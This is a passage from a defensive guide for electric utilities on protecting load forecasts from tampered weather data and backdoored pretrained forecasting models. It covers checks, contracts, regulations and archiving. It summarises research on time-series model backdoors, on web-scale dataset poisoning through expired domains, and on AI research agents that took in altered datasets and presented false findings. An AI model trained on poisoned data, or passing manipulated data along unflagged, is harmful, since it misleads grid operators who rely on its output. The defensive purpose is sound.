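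A utility using a pretrained model is probably in a worse position, because its own load history is tiny compared with the original training data and it is likely to fine-tune lightly. Xiang and colleagues retrained every weight, while Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 with LoRA, which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nobody in these studies tested whether light fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a pretrained model, so a utility shouldn't count on it.

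Fine-tuning can also make a good forecast much worse. In the FETS benchmark, it raised Chronos-2's error for German load from 0.027 to 0.160. The model's 80% range, which should contain the actual load 80% of the time, contained it 94% of the time before fine-tuning and only 27% afterwards. Load forecasts for France and California also got worse. Kaljevic and colleagues retrained all the weights on several years of hourly data and found that fine-tuning improved forecasts for all three of their load datasets. The Chronos-2 documentation recommends fine-tuning only on collections of about 100 or more series, which may explain the failures, although Kaljevic and colleagues succeeded with far fewer. Fine-tuning is worth trying to improve accuracy, provided the model is tested afterwards, but it is a poor way to make an untrusted file safe.

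### The checks, from download to live use

The utility should first confirm who published the model. It should follow the link from the publisher's own website or paper instead of searching a model repository by name, and check that the account belongs to the publisher. It should also read the licence, because some publishers allow downloads for research but not for commercial use. Anyone who fine-tuned or converted the original model is also part of the supply chain and belongs on the tracing diagram.

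Next, the utility should choose one exact version and keep its own copy, because scripts that fetch the latest version each time will install a replaced file without anyone noticing. For every file in the copy, including the configuration files, the utility should record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do. Somebody could change a model's settings without touching its weights. The published settings for TiRex-2, for example, limit it to the last 2,048 time steps, although the model can handle more.

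A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the utility recorded it, but not who made it. A digital signature can show who made the file if the publisher signs its weights and the utility gets the publisher's public key from a reliable source. If there is no signature, the utility can ask the publisher to confirm the hash through a separate channel, then add its own signature to the approved copy so that its systems will load only that copy. A signature doesn't protect against the attacker in BadTime, who would sign the backdoored model.

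The utility should choose safetensors or another format that can't run code. If only a pickle file is available, it should convert the file to one of those formats on an expendable computer. It should refuse custom code that nobody on its staff has read.

The utility should first load the model on an isolated machine with no internet connection, stored passwords or route to the control room. It can then watch for attempts to open a network connection or write unexpected files. The supporting software needs the same care as the model, since a malicious library can do as much damage as a malicious weights file. These precautions also make sense when the weights are in a safe format, because the program that reads them may have flaws.

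Accuracy tests come after that. The best test data is the utility's own load from after the model's release, because the developer can't have trained on it. The test should use archived weather forecasts and report results separately for holidays and for the hottest and coldest days. It takes little computing time. Hertel and colleagues estimate that Chronos-2 can produce a year of hourly forecasts for one control area in about 11 minutes on a single graphics processor.

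The utility should run a simple local model on the same days as the pretrained model. If the pretrained model isn't clearly better, there is little reason to accept a file that nobody can fully check. Obermeier and colleagues expect pretrained models to replace many locally trained ones, but the local model would still be worth keeping as a check on live forecasts. There is no particular reason to expect a trigger made for Chronos-2 to affect a regression that the utility fitted itself.

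Finally, the utility should limit how far the live forecast can move from the local one. In the invented region from the previous section, suppose the difference between the two forecasts normally has a standard deviation of 400 MW. The utility sets the limit at 1,200 MW, beyond which the system uses the local forecast and alerts an operator. A backdoor that pushed the forecast down by 3,000 MW would almost certainly fail, but one that pushed it down by 700 MW would usually get through. With hourly forecasts and normally distributed differences, the limit would also cause about 24 false alarms a year. A lower limit would catch smaller attacks but cause more false alarms, which operators might start to ignore.

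The comparison also fails if both models receive the same badly wrong temperature, because both forecasts will move together. A second local model that uses only the calendar and past load would be less accurate, but false weather data wouldn't affect it.

TimeGPT has to be vetted differently because the customer has no weights to hash or load in isolation, and may not notice when the company changes the model. The customer can still test the forecasts, compare them with a local model and limit them. Rerunning a fixed set of old inputs every week would show whether the forecasts had changed, but any other safeguard depends on the contract.

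### Downloaded AI weather models

Some utilities and many vendors may prefer to run a published AI weather model, such as GraphCast or the AIFS, themselves. The same checks on the publisher, licence, version, hash, signature, file format and first loading apply. A utility that buys forecasts from a vendor can ask which version the vendor runs and whether it verifies the hash before each update.

The utility should run the accuracy test on a period after the last year of the model's training data, including any fine-tuning data, and compare the forecasts with readings from its own thermometers as well as with ERA5. A physics-based forecast for the same hours can replace the simple local model. Limits on the output can include physical ones, such as no sunlight at night, and a maximum difference from the physics-based forecast.

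The backdoor results apply less directly to global models. The weather data in the BadTime study was one year of 21 measurements taken every ten minutes, while a global model uses a grid with millions of values. A trigger for a global model would also have to survive data assimilation, unless the attacker could change the starting data after that step. A utility that downloads the starting data itself should therefore protect those files as carefully as the model weights.

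## Reading contracts and regulations for data-integrity promises

A utility can inspect a model file it has downloaded, but it can't inspect the vendor computers that produce weather data and forecasts. For that output, it depends on what the vendor has promised and what the law requires. Most of these promises cover whether the data arrives, and few cover whether it is correct.

### Availability, accuracy and integrity

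Availability means files arrive on time. Accuracy means a forecast is close to the weather that follows, or a reading is close to the real temperature. Integrity means that the data came from the source the supplier named and that nobody altered it on the way.

A forecaster cannot honestly guarantee accuracy on a particular day. The forecasts for California in August 2020 were badly wrong, with no sign of tampering. But a vendor knows which sources it uses and controls its own servers, so a utility can much more reasonably ask it to make promises about data integrity.

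The public centres make almost no legal promises about their data. NOAA provides its data as is, without a warranty and at the user's risk. ECMWF publishes its open data under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which disclaims any warranty about accuracy or errors, "whether or not known or discoverable". The licence alone would not require ECMWF to report an error it knew about.

In practice, both centres do better than that by announcing major upgrades in advance, and NOAA gave notice of its July 2026 correction to the National Blend. But users had no contractual right to have the archive repaired as well.

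Commercial contracts vary, and large buyers negotiate their own, but a typical one includes a service level, which is a measurable promise with a small refund if the vendor misses it. A vendor that promises 99.9% availability, for example, can be offline for 43 minutes in a 30-day month without owing a refund. It also owes no refund if every file arrives on time but one week's temperatures are 5 °C too high, because its availability is still 100%.

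Contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Say a utility pays $3,000 a month and a false temperature makes its load forecast 600 MW too low for four hours. If replacement power costs $200 per megawatt-hour more than planned, the mistake costs $480,000. A cap of $36,000 would cover 7.5% of that, even if the utility could prove that the vendor was at fault. (These figures are invented.)

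Some buyers may get an accuracy target in the contract, but an average can hide a short period of corrupted data. If forecasts miss by an average of 1.5 °C on 27 days and by 5 °C on the other three, the monthly average is 1.85 °C, which would still meet a 2 °C target. The contract could also require a written explanation whenever the error stays above 4 °C for six hours. Vendors should find that easier to accept than a penalty, since such errors sometimes have innocent causes.

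An accuracy target also needs an agreed set of observations to measure against. If the vendor scores its forecasts against its own processed observations, a false reading can make a bad forecast look good. The utility should name the weather stations used for scoring in the contract and include at least one thermometer of its own.

NOAA and ECMWF give no warranty on their data, so a vendor that builds on it and guarantees accuracy would take on a risk that its suppliers have refused. That risk is a fair reason to refuse an accuracy guarantee, but it hardly justifies refusing to name the sources.

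### What US standards ask of operating data

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards bind companies that NERC has registered, such as grid operators, power station owners and many distribution utilities. They do not bind companies that only sell weather data, or utilities too small to register.

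TOP-003 comes closest to a rule on data quality. It applies to transmission operators and to balancing authorities, the organisations that keep generation and load equal in their areas. Each must write a specification listing the data it needs and who must supply it. NERC's *TOP-003-7* also requires the specification to cover deadlines, a format, secure transfer, ways to correct data, and "performance criteria for the availability and accuracy of data and information, as applicable". The final draft of NERC's *TOP-003-6* (2023) has the same clauses on accuracy and correction, and the resulting version 6.1 took effect on 1 July 2025.

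The standard sets no accuracy figure. Each operator chooses its own, and the phrase "as applicable" allows it to have none. The operator can list data from outside the high-voltage grid, which could include weather data, but only registered companies must comply.

Suppose an operator used TOP-003 to ask local utilities for the kind of weather history that MISO collects. The utilities would have to meet the operator's accuracy criteria, even if their data vendors had promised no accuracy at all. A utility that receives such a request should copy the criteria into its vendor contract or tell the operator that it can't vouch for the data.

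Enforcement is fairly light. A company that misses only one item in the specification, such as accuracy, falls into the lowest of four severity levels. Companies also have to keep proof of compliance for only the most recent 90 days, although an auditor can ask for other, older evidence. The rain gauge tampering in Colorado went on for almost a year, so by the end of a similar case, a supplier might have discarded its proof of what it sent in the first months.

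IRO-010 sets similar rules for data sent to reliability coordinators, which oversee larger areas. The October 2022 draft of NERC's *IRO-010-5* (2022) had a clause for cases where a company uses an intermediary to pass along data "unaltered" from its originators. The final draft of TOP-003-6, which came from the same revision project, has no such clause. The proposed clause covered only intermediaries subject to the standard, so it would not have applied to a weather reseller, but its wording is still a good model for a weather contract.

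A newer standard, NERC's *BAL-007-1*, requires balancing authorities to look ahead for energy shortages. FERC has approved the energy assessment rules, as RTO Insider's *BAL-007* (2025) reported. Each assessment must account for forecast demand, but the standard has no rule about the weather data behind the forecast. It does require a scenario in which demand is higher than forecast, which gives some protection against a falsely low load forecast, whatever the cause, if the operator makes the scenario severe enough.

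### Does CIP-013 cover weather feeds and forecasting models?

CIP-013, NERC's standard on supply-chain cybersecurity, does not cover most weather feeds. The stated purpose of *CIP-013-3* (2024) is to reduce risks to "BES Cyber Systems". These are computer systems whose failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm the Bulk Electric System (BES), roughly the high-voltage grid. A false day-ahead forecast usually takes hours to cause trouble.

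The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power's *CIP-013 Supply Chain Cyber Security Risk Management Plan* (2024) shows how a utility applies CIP-013. The requirements apply only to systems that NERC's rules class as high or medium impact. The plan covers hardware, software and services bought for those systems, along with the systems that control electronic and physical access to them.

The standard has no category for weather data or forecasting models, so the answers below follow from its general scope.

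| What the utility obtains | Does CIP-013 apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Weather feed for a load model on the office network | No |
| Forecasting program installed on a high- or medium-impact control system | Yes, as vendor software |
| Pretrained model file installed on that system | Probably, if it came from a vendor |
| Hourly temperatures that the program receives | Probably not, because the standard covers the security of products and services, not whether incoming values are true |
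| Forecasting computer on the same protected network, but not part of the control system | Not under version 3, but the draft of version 4 would include it |

The third row is uncertain because utilities can download models such as Chronos-2 free, without signing a contract. *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirement in Depth Part 1* (2019), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, pointed out that the first version of the standard defined "vendor" only in text that regulators could not enforce. It advised caution in relying on that definition. A utility would be wise to treat the publisher of a free model as a vendor.

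Even where CIP-013 applies, it does not guarantee a good contract. A note in version 2 excludes the actual contract terms and the vendor's performance under them from what the utility must implement. For example, the utility needs a process for seeking notice of security incidents, but it can comply even if the vendor refuses to give notice.

FERC considers NERC's present supply-chain standards inadequate, and its *Order No. 912* (2025) directed NERC to close the gaps. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting draft of CIP-013-4. Before putting a product or service into use, a utility would have to repeat any risk assessment older than 24 months for high-impact systems or 36 months for medium-impact ones. It would also have to reassess vendors periodically during a contract and track its response to each risk it found.

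The draft would also add "Protected Cyber Assets", which include less critical computers on the same protected network as a control system. This is probably the most important change for forecasting, since a utility may keep its forecasting server on that network. NERC has to finish the work by 21 May 2027, and the standard would take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 18 months after FERC approves it. If FERC approved it on the day of the deadline, it would take effect on 1 January 2029.

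Without waiting for the rule, a utility could reassess its weather vendors every two years and after events such as Vaisala's purchase of the AI forecaster Atmo, even if CIP-013 doesn't cover their feeds.

### AI and CAISO's work on data quality

None of these standards has a requirement specific to AI. NERC's regional bodies are discussing AI with the industry. Texas RE (2026), for example, held a talk in March about AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks. Such talks can influence what utilities do, but they don't create any duties.

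California's grid operator, CAISO, held a session the same month called "Operational Requirements Data Quality". The "operational requirements" are the amounts of reserve that the grid needs, not requirements for data suppliers. CAISO's *Forecasting Forum* (2026) describes how CAISO's own staff identify and classify unusual data, then set acceptable ranges and discard values outside them.

CAISO's procedure matters because operators base reserves on the largest past errors. Suppose an operator has 40 past forecast errors and sets its reserve at the third largest, 700 MW. If a data fault turned three of them into errors of 2,000 MW, the reserve would rise to 2,000 MW, while the median error would hardly change. The procedure should prevent some of this unnecessary reserve, but it places no obligation on weather vendors.

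CAISO also presented ideas for improving load forecasts. It might ask very large electricity users for data, including their schedules, metered demand and operating limits. These ideas set no requirements for weather suppliers.

### Europe's rules

NIS2, the European Union's general cybersecurity directive, defines its scope by company and service. It requires most medium-sized and large electricity companies to manage risks to the computer systems they use, including risks from their direct suppliers. A utility may therefore have to manage risks from its weather vendor even if the vendor has no connection to a control system. EU countries implement NIS2 through their own laws, so the details and enforcement differ between countries.

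NIS2 does not list weather forecasting as a sector, so a weather vendor has duties of its own only if it qualifies in another way, for example as a cloud provider. Its customers may still pass requirements on to it through contracts.

The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the authenticity or integrity of data. Altering a forecast on a vendor's server could count, even if every file arrived on time. Heating a thermometer is a harder case, because the computers would have stored and sent its readings correctly.

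The utility must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours of becoming aware. A final report is normally due within a month of the fuller notice. Because the time limit starts when the utility becomes aware, a vendor that is slow to report an incident doesn't necessarily put the utility in breach, but the utility may keep using false data until it finds out.

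The EU also has a network code on cybersecurity for electricity, in force since June 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies without national legislation, but authorities and grid operators are introducing its duties in stages. The strictest duties apply to companies whose failure could seriously disrupt electricity flows between countries. The code's supply-chain controls cover, for example, the right to audit how a supplier designs and develops its products.

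Whether those controls cover a weather feed depends on the process that uses it. A feed used in a national operator's load forecast is more likely to be covered than one used in a small town's. Like the American standards, NIS2 and the code set no limit on errors in temperature data.

### Government advice on AI data

In May 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and gradual changes that make old training data a poor guide to new conditions. The agencies advise organisations to record where data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and check data before training on it.

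This is advice, and a utility does not break the law just by ignoring it. But it describes the weather data problem better than the binding American standards do, because it covers the data itself as well as the computers that hold it. A utility can make parts of it binding on a vendor by copying them into a contract.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published further advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Wills lists the guidance's four principles in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*: understanding AI, considering whether and how to use it, establishing governance and testing, and building in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

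A load forecast prepared on an office computer may not count as operational technology, but operators use it to decide which power stations to run, so the last principle applies well to forecasting. One way to follow that principle is to keep a simple local model and switch to it when the main forecast looks wrong, as in the previous section.

### Clauses to ask for

A small utility has little bargaining power, especially with a large vendor. It may do better by buying jointly with neighbouring utilities or through an association. If that isn't possible, it can do some of the work itself.

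| Clause | Why a vendor might refuse | What a small utility can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source disclosure | Its mix of sources is a trade secret | Accept the names without the weights, or choose a vendor that publishes its sources |
| Advance notice of model changes | It updates often and must fix faults quickly | Accept same-day notice of urgent fixes, and follow the public centres' notices |
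| Unaltered archives | Storage costs money, and corrected data looks better | Save every file as it arrives |
| Correction log | Admitting errors invites claims | Download the same history again each year and compare the copies |
| Incident notice with a deadline | It wants to investigate before alarming customers | Accept a short first warning, and compare the feed with a second source |
| Audit rights | Visits are costly and might expose other customers' data | Read an independent auditor's report and send written questions |
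| Exit and data return | The archive is a product that it sells | Seek permission to keep data already delivered, or train on public data |

A source-disclosure clause should require the vendor to name its usual and backup sources, and to update the disclosure when either changes. OpenWeather and Pirate Weather already publish much of this information, which weakens the argument that no vendor can. A vendor that still objects may agree to disclose its sources under a confidentiality agreement.

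The notice of changes should cover new versions of the weather model and also changes such as replacing a faulty thermometer or improving a local correction. Even these fixes can make a load forecast worse, as in the earlier example where a repair caused an error of 600 MW. The utility should ask the vendor to supply the old and new feeds together for a period, perhaps 30 days. The utility can then measure the difference and refit its load model before the old feed ends.

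The contract also needs to define "archive", because some vendors may sell a history made by running today's model on past weather. Its consistency can make it useful for training, but it doesn't contain the forecasts customers received at the time, so a utility can't use it to check whether someone altered an old forecast. The contract should specify which kind of history the vendor will supply and require each forecast as issued to include its issue time and model version.

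A good correction log gives the place and time of each changed value, the old and new values, the date of the change and the reason. The vendor can state in the contract that an entry is not an admission of liability. Without a log, a utility that downloads the same weather history twice can find which values changed but must guess why.

Incident clauses often define an incident narrowly, for example as unauthorised access to a customer's data. Heating a thermometer, as somebody apparently did in Paris, might not trigger such a clause. The definition should include any suspected falsification of weather data that the vendor learns of, wherever it happened.

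The starting point of the notice deadline matters as much as its length. A clause might require notice within 24 hours after the vendor confirms an incident, but confirmation can take months or never come. In Paris, people reportedly began investigating only after the second spike. A better clause would start the 24 hours when the vendor has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and would let the vendor send a brief warning that it can later withdraw.

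When a contract ends, the utility may have to delete the vendor's data, including the history it needs to refit its model or investigate an old forecast. The contract might also leave unclear whether the utility can keep using a model trained on that data. The exit clause should cover both the data and the model. It is easiest to negotiate before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale.

A utility that can get only two of these clauses should probably choose incident notice and notice of changes. It can archive the files itself and find many corrections by comparing copies. But it has no similar way to learn that an intruder has been on the vendor's server, and discovering a model change from the forecasts alone may take weeks.

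### What a SOC 2 report covers

Vendors that refuse an audit often offer a SOC 2 report. It is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, though people call it a certificate. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

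Every SOC 2 report covers security, such as who can log in and how the company responds to a break-in. Availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. Processing integrity is the most relevant to weather data because it concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. A utility should check that the report includes it.

Even then, the auditor tests the vendor's controls, not the accuracy of the temperatures. If an airport thermometer reads 5 °C too high and the vendor passes that reading on unchanged, the vendor's processing may be faultless. The audit report also would not show whether a forecast was accurate, or whether three of the vendor's sources shared an origin.

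The audit report's description of the system shows which products the auditor examined. A newly acquired AI forecasting service may not be among them, and the vendor can leave its cloud host's controls out of the audit. The utility should also read the list of failed tests, since a vendor can advertise that it has an audit report even if the report contains exceptions.

Most reports also list controls that the customer must operate. If the vendor assumes that customers protect their passwords and remove former employees' access, an attacker with an account stolen from the utility can bypass controls that passed every test at the vendor.

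## Receiving and storing data so that later changes show

A contract can require a vendor to report every change to its data, but a utility that keeps no record of what it received can't tell whether the vendor complied. Encrypted connections, hashes and digital signatures help detect different kinds of alteration, but none can show that a thermometer reading was correct in the first place.

### What each safeguard proves

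When a utility downloads a forecast over an encrypted connection such as HTTPS, its computer first checks a certificate to confirm it has reached the named site. The two computers then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data and add a check code to each block. If somebody alters a block on the way, the code no longer matches and the connection fails. But these checks don't detect changes an intruder made to the file on the vendor's server before the download.

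As with model files, a hash shows whether two copies of a weather file match. A hash made with SHA-256, a common method, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The utility has to get the hash from a trustworthy source. If it downloads the file and the hash from the same server, an intruder on that server could have replaced both.

A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature remains valid after the file passes through a cloud host or a reseller, whereas an encrypted connection to a reseller proves only that the reseller sent the file.

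Suppose an airport's true temperature is 31 °C, but the file that reaches the utility gives 36 °C. The table shows which safeguards would reveal the error.

| What happened | Encrypted connection | Hash obtained separately from the origin | Origin's signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody changed the file during the download | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody changed the copy at a cloud host | No | Yes | Yes |
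| Somebody changed the value at the origin before it calculated the hash and signed the file | No | No | No |
| Somebody heated the thermometer | No | No | No |

If Météo-France had signed every reading from Charles de Gaulle airport, its signature on the suspicious 21.9 °C would have been valid.

Signing data closer to the instrument would make more of the later changes detectable. Vaisala's *Radiosonde message authentication* examines security weaknesses in the radio messages from weather balloons and the advantages and disadvantages of signing them. A signature would make it harder to imitate a balloon by radio, but it wouldn't correct a faulty sensor's readings.

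### What public weather data offers

Ordinary forecast files don't carry digital signatures, and the GRIB format has no standard field for one. GRIB records the length of each message and marks its end, which lets a program detect a file that was cut short, but not a changed temperature.

Aviation has gone further in places. ICAO (2023), the United Nations aviation agency, included guidance on verifying digital signatures in its user guide for SADIS, a service that distributes aviation forecasts. In an online discussion of an aviation weather format, *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?*, a participant replied that the format had not reached that stage and that a closed network gave some assurance of authenticity. A utility that downloads forecasts over the open internet doesn't have that assurance.

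NOAA checks its own transfers to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Willett, Brannock and colleagues (2023) report in *NOAA Open Data Dissemination* that the programme tracks where the data came from and validates it with checksums, short codes for detecting copying errors. They don't mention a list of checksums for users. The entry for *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)* in Amazon's registry of public data gives the storage location and a way to get notices of new files, but no checksums.

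Amazon's storage attaches a code called an ETag to each file. *aws-s3-integrity-check* explains how an uploader can compare this code with one calculated locally. For a simple upload, the ETag is often the file's MD5 hash, but Amazon calculates it differently for large files uploaded in parts. Researchers also know how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an ETag can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against a dishonest uploader.

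ECMWF's open-data portal lists each file's name, date, size and ID, but not a hash. Every GRIB file comes with an index that has one line per field, according to ECMWF's documentation. A utility can use the index to check that no field is missing, but not that the values are right.

The clearest provision for hashes is in WIS 2.0, the system through which national weather services share data under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). A user subscribes to a message service, receives a notice whenever new data appears, and downloads the file from the address in the notice. The standard for these notices, WMO (2024), recommends but doesn't require an "integrity" field, which holds a hash and the method used to calculate it. At least one script, from the European satellite software group NWP SAF, calculates a SHA-512 hash and fills in the field.

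The stated purpose of the field is to detect corruption during download. The standard allows unencrypted download links, states that it makes no security considerations, and lists no signature among its message properties. Someone able to alter both the notice and the file could make the hashes match. A utility that uses WIS 2.0 should therefore receive the notices over an encrypted connection and save each one with its file.

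The notices also help to track corrections. If a weather service corrects yesterday's three o'clock reading, the new notice should have the same data time as the old one but a later publication time. A utility that saves both notices can see that the reading was corrected, even without an explanation.

### Data that changes after the check

A utility might test and approve a weather dataset in March, then have a script download it again in June to train a model. If the dataset changed in between, the model trains on data that nobody has checked.

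*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how somebody could exploit this gap in large image collections. Their publishers distribute lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of roughly 400 million images. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

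Weather files are mostly on government and large cloud servers, so an expired domain is a less likely problem for a utility. The utility should still train on the stored copy it tested, and compare the hash again just before training.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets copied at predictable times, such as Wikipedia's regular snapshots. An attacker could make a false edit just before a snapshot, which would keep the false text even though moderators usually undo such edits within minutes. Similarly, a utility that copies station readings every night may keep a false value that the weather service later removes.

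One of the proposed defences was to wait before adding new content to a snapshot. Control-room operators need today's temperatures immediately, but the utility can add them to the training history later. A delay of one day would not have helped in Paris, where the first spike reportedly went uninvestigated for at least nine days. If the utility refits its model once or twice a year, a delay of a month would do little harm.

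### Altered copies and AI research agents

Sometimes somebody publishes an altered copy of a dataset elsewhere and leaves the original intact. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (July 2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether AI agents doing research would use such copies. They altered datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They placed the copies on four data-sharing sites and asked three AI systems to research the subjects, without mentioning any dataset.

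The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.6%, the final write-up presented the false finding without a warning. They flagged the manipulation in only 6%, and sometimes they questioned the genuine dataset and accepted the altered one.

In a second set of runs, agents instructed to act as rigorous scientists were still fully misled 16.7% of the time. Adding a structured check of the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who had handled it, reduced this to zero. The agents still used the altered data in 40% of the runs with this check, but each time they detected the problem or added a caveat. With only 150 such runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, even if the runs were independent. The best warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities.

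The experiment didn't cover weather data. The corrupted copies were in private repositories that the researchers made look public to the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would find one on the open web. But an analyst who asks an agent to find ten years of hourly temperatures for Ohio gives it the same freedom to choose a source. It would be safer to give the agent the utility's approved copy and tell it not to search for another. NOAA's terms forbid presenting modified data as original, but someone planting false data would ignore them.

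### What to store

NOAA's archive centre sets a good example for utilities. *World Ocean Database 2023* explains that the centre stores incoming data exactly as received, with a checksum, and keeps all earlier versions if the data changes. Only the newest version is online, so a utility that wants to compare versions should save its own copies. It can't rely on NOAA's cloud programme for this, which Willett and colleagues stress is not an archive.

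| What to keep | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The raw file, exactly as received | The utility can redo any later correction from it |
| Arrival time, as well as the time of issue | It shows what the utility could have known when it made a forecast |
| Vendor, download address and origin | They link the file to the tracing diagram |
| Model name, version and run | They separate data from before and after an upgrade |
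| Hash of the raw file | It shows whether the stored file has changed |
| Log of corrections, with old and new values, date, reason and person | It explains every difference between the raw file and the training copy |

Corrections belong in a new copy, never in the raw file. The same record helps if the utility later has to restore a model.

An intruder who can edit the archive may also be able to edit the list of hashes. One solution is to link each day's list to the previous one:

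today's code = hash of (today's list of file hashes + yesterday's code)

If someone alters a file from March and recalculates its hash, the code for that day changes, and so does every code after it. So the utility needs to protect only the latest code, for example by printing it or sending it to another organisation each day. Someone can later recalculate the chain from the stored files and compare the result with the protected code.

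Storage is affordable. One run of NOAA's new regional model, RRFS, takes about 3.8 gigabytes on the 3-kilometre grid in the version that a university data service distributes (NSF Unidata, *Rapid Refresh Forecast System and RRFS Ensemble Forecast System Output Availability*). Four runs a day come to about 5.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard disk. A utility that needs only a few variables can store much less, but it may not be able to get the others later.

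### A vendor revises last July

In this invented example, a utility downloads a vendor's hourly temperatures for last summer on 5 September 2026 and again on 1 December. The vendor has announced no changes. These are the first four characters of each file's hash.

| File | Hash in September | Hash in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| July | a94b | 52d0 |
| August | e063 | e063 |

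The full hashes for June and August also match, so the utility has to examine only July. It compares the two July files value by value and finds that 155 of the 744 temperatures differ. These are the five hourly readings from noon to four o'clock on every day of the month, and each is 1.5 °C lower in the new file. The monthly average is only 0.3 °C lower, so a chart of monthly averages would hardly show the change. But load in the invented region rises by 300 MW per degree, so the revision is equivalent to 450 MW of load at the time of day when demand for cooling is high.

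The hashes don't show which version is right. The vendor may have corrected a thermometer that was overheating in the sun, but somebody who wanted the load model to overestimate the effect of heat could also have made the same change. The utility should ask the vendor why the data changed and whether the live feed changed in the same way. It should also compare both versions with readings from its own thermometers. It should keep both files in the archive and record the vendor's answer in the log.

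If the vendor had revised the data before 5 September, the hashes would have matched, so the first download should happen soon after the data appears.

A file's hash can change even when its weather data hasn't. Carlini and colleagues noted that harmless changes such as resizing an image make a hash comparison fail. The same happens with weather files when a vendor changes the compression or adds the download date. ECMWF's *Migration to GRIB2 data format* describes a move to a newer version of GRIB, which ECMWF will use to deliver its next reanalysis, ERA6. A file converted to the new format will have a new hash even if every temperature is the same. In that case the utility should decode both files and compare the values, ignoring differences small enough to come from rounding.

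### Upgrades and retirements

Version labels matter even if nobody tampers with the data. In June 2023, ECMWF refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometres and, as EPRI noted, also changed the forecast model and data assimilation. If the old grid put a utility's valley at an average height of 400 metres and the new one puts it at 250, the new forecasts might be about 1 °C warmer there, because air is usually warmer lower down.

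If the old forecasts ran 1 °C too cool and the new ones are accurate, a correction based on equal amounts of both would add 0.5 °C. The corrected new forecasts would then be 0.5 °C too warm, an error of 150 MW at 300 MW per degree. With a version label on every file, the utility could calculate the correction from the new forecasts alone.

The label in the data may not show which model version produced a forecast. The example index line in ECMWF's *AIFS (Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System) Data* gives the experiment version as 0001. ECMWF uses that number for its operational forecasts both before and after an upgrade, so the utility has to record the model version itself.

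Planned launch dates are a poor basis for labelling files by model. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) gave 31 August for the launch of RRFS, and an updated notice in August gave 6 October. Amazon's registry later showed 14 October, but RRFS launched on 3 November. A utility that labelled its files by the first date would have put the wrong model name on nine weeks of data. Notices can also come late. The National Weather Service issued one for its AI model AIGFS at 19:20 UTC on 27 July, although the upgrade applied from that day's 12:00 run.

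RRFS replaced NAM and several smaller systems, but HRRR is still running. According to its *Webinar Notes* (2026), the National Weather Service expects to retire HRRR when it upgrades the part of RRFS that calculates air motion, but it has set no date.

NAM's users had little time to compare it with the finished RRFS. The agency planned a test period of at least 30 days and said it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to keep both systems in service. Test output from RRFS had been available for more than a year, but the system was still under development. Amazon lists a separate location for the operational files, so a utility that has saved both test and operational files needs the download address to tell them apart.

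The change could matter in winter to utilities east of the Appalachians, where cold air sometimes gets trapped against the mountains. The agency says RRFS probably predicts this less well than NAM did. If the new forecasts are too warm on those days, a load model trained on NAM will predict too little heating demand.

Even official descriptions of a new model need checking against its files. NOAA's launch announcement lists a forecast range of seven days for RRFS and four days for HRRR. But the RRFS files that NSF Unidata distributes stop at 84 hours (three and a half days), and HRRR's longest runs reach 48 hours (two days).

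The National Weather Service plans no public archive of RRFS forecasts and says it lacks the resources to supply enough data for training AI models. A utility that uses HRRR should therefore start saving RRFS forecasts now, along with HRRR forecasts for the same hours. The utility will then have past RRFS forecasts to train a replacement model on when HRRR ends, and can compare the two systems directly in its own territory.

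## Screening weather history before training and recovering from bad data

Hashes can't show whether a stored temperature was right when it arrived, so a utility should screen the values before fitting a load model to ten years of weather. The simplest checks come first because they remove gross errors that would distort the more sensitive checks.

### Physical limits, gaps and frozen values

Range limits work on stored history much as they do on a live feed. If the history holds several weather variables, they can also be checked against each other. The dew point, the temperature at which air becomes saturated, can't be above the air temperature. Sunlight must be zero at night, so sunlight data can reveal timestamp errors. If the first sunlight appears an hour before sunrise all summer but not in winter, somebody probably mishandled daylight saving time. That mistake hardly changes the daily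 average temperature, but it pairs every summer hour's load with weather from the wrong hour.

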